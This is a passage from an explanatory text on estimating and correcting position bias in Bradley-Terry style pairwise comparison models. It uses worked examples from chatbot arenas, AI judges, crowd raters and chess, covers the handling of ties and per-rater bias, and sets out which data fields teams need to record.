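With two systems, the model is simple enough to fit by hand. Suppose system X beats system Y in 64% of comparisons when X appears first and in 54% when it appears second. As before, *d* is X's score minus Y's.

| Order | X wins | Log-odds | In the model |
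|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 64% | 0.575 | *d* + γ |
| X second | 54% | 0.160 | *d* − γ |

The score gap *d* is half the sum of the two log-odds, about 0.37, and the position bias γ is half their difference, about 0.21. Setting γ to zero gives a win rate of 59.1%.

If X appears first in half of the comparisons, counting its wins gives 59.0%, so a bias of this size hardly needs correcting in balanced data. If X appears first in 80% of them, the count gives 62%, about three points too high. The model still gives 59.1%, because it treats the results in each order separately, but the uneven order makes this estimate less precise. With 1,000 comparisons, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of 3.1 points when the order is balanced and 3.8 points when it is split 80–20. The 80–20 design would need about 50% more comparisons to match the balanced design's precision.

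The 59.1% estimate also depends on the assumption that position shifts every choice. The position-only account, in which some answers are given regardless of content, fits the same two win rates just as well. If a tenth of all answers are of this kind and all go to the first response, X wins 60% of the remaining answers. If a fifth are, and three-quarters of those go to the first response, X wins 61.3% of the rest. Two win rates aren't enough to tell which account is right, though data from a wider range of pairs could be.

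With many systems, software finds the scores and γ together, adjusting them until the predicted number of wins equals the actual number, both for each system and for the first position. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a free package that can include an order effect. Definitions of the parameter vary, so readers should check them before comparing values. The γ of 0.21 in the example would be 1.23 in the odds form, −0.21 in the package by Mattos and Ramos, which attaches the effect to the second item, and 0.42 in Glickman's notation.

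Meng, Le and colleagues (2026) used this model in *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task*. They had an AI judge make 9,000 comparisons of rules for detecting suspicious computer activity, with the presentation order balanced. They estimated γ together with the scores of the methods that wrote the rules, then set γ to zero to calculate the reported win rates.

Averaging each pair's results over the two orders differs slightly from fitting γ. In *DIAL*, a study of AI judges, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that averaged win rates generally do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, suppose γ is 1, A scores 1 above B, and B scores 1 above C. The averaged results give log-odds of 0.80 for each of these pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, A should then beat C with log-odds of 1.60, but the averaged figure is 1.67. With a γ of 0.2, the discrepancy is too small to matter.

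### When the order never varies

If X always appears first, the data contain only the top row of the table, and the model has to estimate two unknowns from one number, 0.575. X might be better by 0.575 with no position bias, or the systems might be equal with a γ of 0.575. Both explanations predict the same 64% win rate for X.

Adding more systems does not always solve this. Suppose a team compares several new models with several old ones and always shows the new one first. Raising every new model's score by 0.3 and lowering γ by 0.3 leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the team can't tell from the data whether the new models are better. If the team also compared some old models with each other in both orders, it could estimate γ from those comparisons and use it to correct the rest. That works only if position has the same effect in both kinds of comparison.

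Cai and colleagues give the exact condition for separating γ from the scores. The comparisons must link all the systems together, and they must contain at least one closed loop in which the order effects do not cancel. The simplest loop is a single pair shown in both orders. A triangle can also work, even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose A appears before B, B before C, and A before C:

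$$(s_A - s_B + \gamma) + (s_B - s_C + \gamma) - (s_A - s_C + \gamma) = \gamma$$

The scores cancel and leave γ. The model can therefore correct the earlier example, in which a program always showed the higher-listed system first. The five systems were equally good, and each beat every system below it 52.5% of the time. This constant lead suggests position bias, because real differences in quality would have added up along the list, and the first system would have beaten the last more often than it beat the second.

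But this approach relies on scores adding up exactly, which they don't in real votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena and found that votes between related models are more one-sided than the models' scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decided votes, but their results against the same other models imply only 60.3%.

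Suppose the 70B model had always appeared first in these comparisons, and the 8B model had appeared first against every model except the 70B. The order effects would cancel only in the indirect figure. The statistical model would therefore attribute the gap between 60.3% and 64.7% to position and estimate γ at about 0.19, even if voters had no position bias. Showing a pair in both orders avoids this problem because the two systems' scores cancel without relying on comparisons with any other system.

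### The missing constant in arena rankings

Chatbot arenas already format their data in a way that suits this model. *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, describes the regression used to rank the chatbots. Each vote is a row of numbers, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left model wins and 0 if the right one does.

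The formula has no constant term, so swapping left and right in any row would flip the signs and the outcome but leave the scores the same. Adding a column with a 1 in every row would let the fit account for side. The column's coefficient, γ, would be the log-odds that the left answer wins when the two models have equal scores.

LMSYS added other columns to control for style, such as the difference in length between the two answers. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of model for people's votes on assistants that AI agents had trained. Like LMSYS, it included style terms but no constant, although Scale AI's arena includes both.

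When sides are random, a constant would barely change the ranking. It would mainly measure the bias, which large arenas could do precisely. The main analysis by Bakshi and colleagues used 1.14 million decided votes, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.1 percentage points for an even split. The first ratings in *RSI Arena* used 795 votes, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points, enough to detect only a fairly large bias.

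Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, come close to reporting this measurement. They analysed 137,293 decided votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Model A won 49.94% of the time, with a margin of error of less than 0.3 points, and they conclude that position bias is negligible.

If "A" always means the same side of the screen, the even split would be the best evidence so far that arena voters have almost no average position bias. Zilinskas and colleagues also describe the result as consistent with the balanced construction of the public dataset. If the dataset's makers shuffled the labels after people voted, as happened in *Automated Concept Discovery*, the even split is not evidence about the voters. A description of how they assigned the labels would settle this.

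### Ties can hide part of the effect

Arena voters often declare a tie, and how analysts count ties affects γ. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers based on scientific literature, duplicates every vote and counts half of the tied votes as wins for the first model and half as wins for the second. Huang and colleagues similarly count a tie, or a vote of "both are bad", as half a win for each model.

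Splitting ties evenly is a reasonable way to rank systems, but it pulls the estimate of γ toward zero. Suppose voters choose the first of two equally good answers in 55% of decided votes, so γ is 0.2, and 35% of all votes are ties. Splitting the ties lowers the first position's share to 53.2% and the estimated γ to 0.13. Bakshi and colleagues found ties in 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of votes between versions of the same model. With 44% ties, the estimate would be 0.11. The bias would appear to differ between the two groups even though voters chose the first answer equally often in decided votes.

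A model that treats ties as a third outcome avoids this. For a score gap *d*, the three probabilities are in the proportions

$$\text{first wins} : \text{second wins} : \text{tie} \;=\; e^{(d+\gamma)/2} \;:\; e^{-(d+\gamma)/2} \;:\; \nu$$

The parameter ν (nu) controls how common ties are. The ratio of wins for the first answer to wins for the second is *e* to the power *d* + γ for any ν, so γ means the same thing as in a model of decided votes. In the example, ν is about 1.08, and the model predicts 35.7% wins for the first answer, 29.3% for the second and 35% ties.

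### When one γ is not enough

A single γ assumes that position has the same effect in every comparison. Glickman's chess model relaxes this by letting the effect change with the players' average strength:

$$\gamma_{ij} = a + b\,\frac{s_i + s_j}{2}$$

Glickman used 24,888 games from the US Chess Open to fit a model in which the order effect varies with the players' strength. White won 54.5% of decisive games between two evenly matched players of average strength, and 55.4% between two strong ones. The 95% interval for the slope *b* starts at zero, so the evidence that white's advantage grows with strength is modest. The model with a varying order effect scored best on Glickman's measure of fit, but a model with no order effect scored better than one with a constant effect. White clearly has an advantage in these games, so the measure does not seem reliable here.

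The idea may be more useful for raters than for chess players. In the formula from the Swedish experiments with attractive and unattractive pairs, the order effect also changes linearly with the quality of the pair. But researchers would need to know the quality of each response to use it, because a chatbot's overall score is a poor guide to the quality of any one answer.

Position might also matter more for some systems than for others. A system that writes very long answers could lose more by appearing second, when raters have less patience. Analysts can allow for this by scoring "X shown first" and "X shown second" as two separate competitors. This nearly doubles the number of parameters, so it requires much more data.

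Using a single γ for all topics can give the wrong winner when the bias varies between topics. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and raters compare them equally often on code and on other topics. The first response has a 55% chance of being chosen on code and a 45% chance on other topics. X appears first in 80% of the code comparisons and 20% of the others.

| Subject | X's share when first | X's share when second | X's overall share |
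|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 55% | 45% | 53% |
| Other | 45% | 55% | 53% |
| Both together | 53% | 53% | 53% |

X appears first in exactly half of the comparisons and has the same win rate in both orders, so the model estimates a γ of zero and treats X's lead as real. Giving each subject its own γ corrects this mistake. For HelpSteer3-Preference, separate γ terms for code and other subjects would be a sensible starting point.

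### Raters who click left

Differences between raters require more elaborate models. CrowdBT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, gives each rater *k* a reliability η between 0 and 1. The chance that the rater prefers *i* to *j* is

$$P = \eta_k\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j - s_i)$$

A rater with η = 1 follows the scores, and one with η = 0 reverses them. With η = 0.5, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen whatever its score, so the rater's choices do not affect the ranking.

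CrowdBT has no term for position. When the order is random, a rater who always clicks left picks the better response about half the time, so CrowdBT estimates the rater's reliability, η, at near 0.5, the value for someone who chooses at random. Ignoring this rater does no harm, because the choices contain no information about the responses. But if the better response is on the left in 80% of the rater's pairs, CrowdBT estimates an η near 0.8 and gives the choices considerable weight.

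The method also loses information from raters who sometimes click left regardless of content. Suppose 30% of a rater's answers automatically go to the left response and the rest depend on content. Every click on the right is then a real judgment, but when the two responses are equally good, a click on the left has only a 54% chance of being one. CrowdBT can't use this difference because it discounts both clicks equally.

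Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, designed a model called factorBT to make use of it. When position is the only source of bias, the chance that rater *k* chooses the left response is

$$P(\text{left chosen}) = (1-\lambda_k)\,\sigma(d) + \lambda_k\,\sigma(r_k)$$

Here *d* is the left response's score minus the right one's. The rater gives a share λ of answers without regard to content, and σ(*r*) is the share of those answers that favor the left response. This is the position-only account with separate values for each rater, whereas the model by Xu and colleagues gives each rater a shift. Bugakova and colleagues also allow for other irrelevant features, such as a page's background design, by replacing *r* with a weighted sum of them.

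Bugakova and colleagues first tested factorBT on workers' judgments of which of two texts was harder to read. The data contain 13,856 comparisons by 624 workers, and some of the 490 texts had known difficulty levels. They then added simulated workers who always chose the left text, until half of all workers were simulated. The factorBT ranking stayed about as accurate as before, while the rankings from the other models, including CrowdBT, became less accurate.

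The simulated workers behaved exactly as factorBT assumes biased workers behave, so this result was expected. factorBT was also the most accurate model before the simulated workers were added, which Bugakova and colleagues take as evidence of position bias among the real workers. That is plausible, but a more flexible model can also fit better for other reasons. Swapping the left and right texts for a random half of the workers would have been a more direct test.

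In another test, workers compared the first page of Google's results for a search with the fifth page of results from Yandex, the Russian search company where the researchers worked. Google should obviously win. Both factorBT and the plain Bradley–Terry model still ranked Google higher after left-clicking workers were added, but only the factorBT estimate remained stable.

The last test compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a deliberately altered search, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry". This time, half of the simulated workers always clicked left and half always chose Yandex. Both factorBT and CrowdBT correctly favoured Yandex, and CrowdBT was more stable. Bugakova and colleagues say this case needs more study.

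One possible reason is that Yandex had the better page in this test, so the workers who always chose it were always right. CrowdBT would have rated these workers as highly reliable and gained from their answers, whereas factorBT could have treated them as bias. If so, CrowdBT's advantage would disappear in a test where the simulated workers always chose the worse search engine. The result is still a warning that a model can mistake agreement for bias when a feature such as a company's page design nearly always accompanies the better answer.

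### Unreliable or only biased?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, combine reliability and position differently. In their model, the log-odds that judge *k* chooses the first response are

$$a_k\,d + \gamma_k + \text{terms for length and model family}$$

The sensitivity *a* is how strongly the judge responds to differences in quality, and γ is that judge's order effect. The family term allows for AI judges that favour responses from models related to them.

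Liu and colleagues show that leaving out γ makes a biased judge seem less sensitive than it is, even when the presentation order is perfectly balanced. For close pairs, the estimated sensitivity is about 1 − *D*² times the true value, where *D* is the share of evenly matched pairs in which the judge picks the first response minus the share in which it picks the second.

| First-choice rate on even pairs | *D* | Estimated sensitivity, as a share of the true value |
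|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 99% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |

All 65,208 judgments in the study came from AI judges. Among 15 of these judges, the shrinkage closely matched the formula, and adding a position term reduced prediction error by 14% to 23% across four datasets. The study used human votes only for comparison. On one benchmark, the AI judges' corrected ranking of six models matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes, while their uncorrected ranking reversed the top two.

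These gains probably would not carry over to an average human rater. At a first-choice rate of 55%, the correction to sensitivity is only 1%. It could matter for the few raters with a strong position bias, because without it, a project that drops its least sensitive raters might remove someone who judges quality well but strongly favors one position. The same equation would work for people if researchers replaced the family term with one relevant to human raters.

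### What the data must record

Each correction needs particular information, which teams have to save while the raters are working.

| Model | What it estimates besides the scores | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Beaver | One γ for everyone | Displayed order, which must vary |
| Version with ties | γ and how common ties are | Displayed order, with ties kept as ties |
| Glickman | A γ that changes with average strength | Displayed order and a wide range of strengths |
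| CrowdBT | Each rater's reliability | Rater identity |
| factorBT | Each rater's share of position-only answers and favoured side | Displayed order and rater identity |
| *OSCAR* | Each rater's sensitivity and γ | Displayed order and rater identity |

The model needs to know the order in which the responses were displayed, and this information is easy to lose. If an analyst treats the "chosen" response in a preference dataset as the first one shown, the first response wins every comparison and the estimate of γ grows without limit. Liu and colleagues also warn that relabelling the preferred response as A erases the displayed order. An extra column recording which response was on the left would preserve it.

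A rater identifier, which can be an anonymous number, is useful even for estimating a single γ, because one person's choices are not independent. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, 95% intervals calculated as if judgments of the same prompt were independent contained the true value only about 83% of the time. Intervals for human data should account for both shared prompts and shared raters.

Estimating a separate bias for every rater takes many comparisons. The workers in the reading test made only about 22 each. At that number, even an estimate of how often a person picks the first option has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, and factorBT has to estimate two quantities for each worker. The margin falls to 10 points with 100 comparisons and about 4 points with 500. Most visitors to a public arena vote only a few times, so arenas can estimate the average bias but not each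 visitor's bias.

When raters have judged only a few pairs, researchers can estimate their biases better by assuming that the biases are spread around a common average. Suppose that average is zero and the γ values have a standard deviation of 0.2. If a rater picks the first response in 14 of 20 evenly matched pairs, the raw rate is 70%, but the model would estimate about 53.5% because such a result could easily be due to chance. For a rater who picks it in 300 of 500, the model would estimate about 58%, close to the raw 60%. This approach works better for raters with mild biases than for the few who always click one side, because it would underestimate their bias until they had made many choices.
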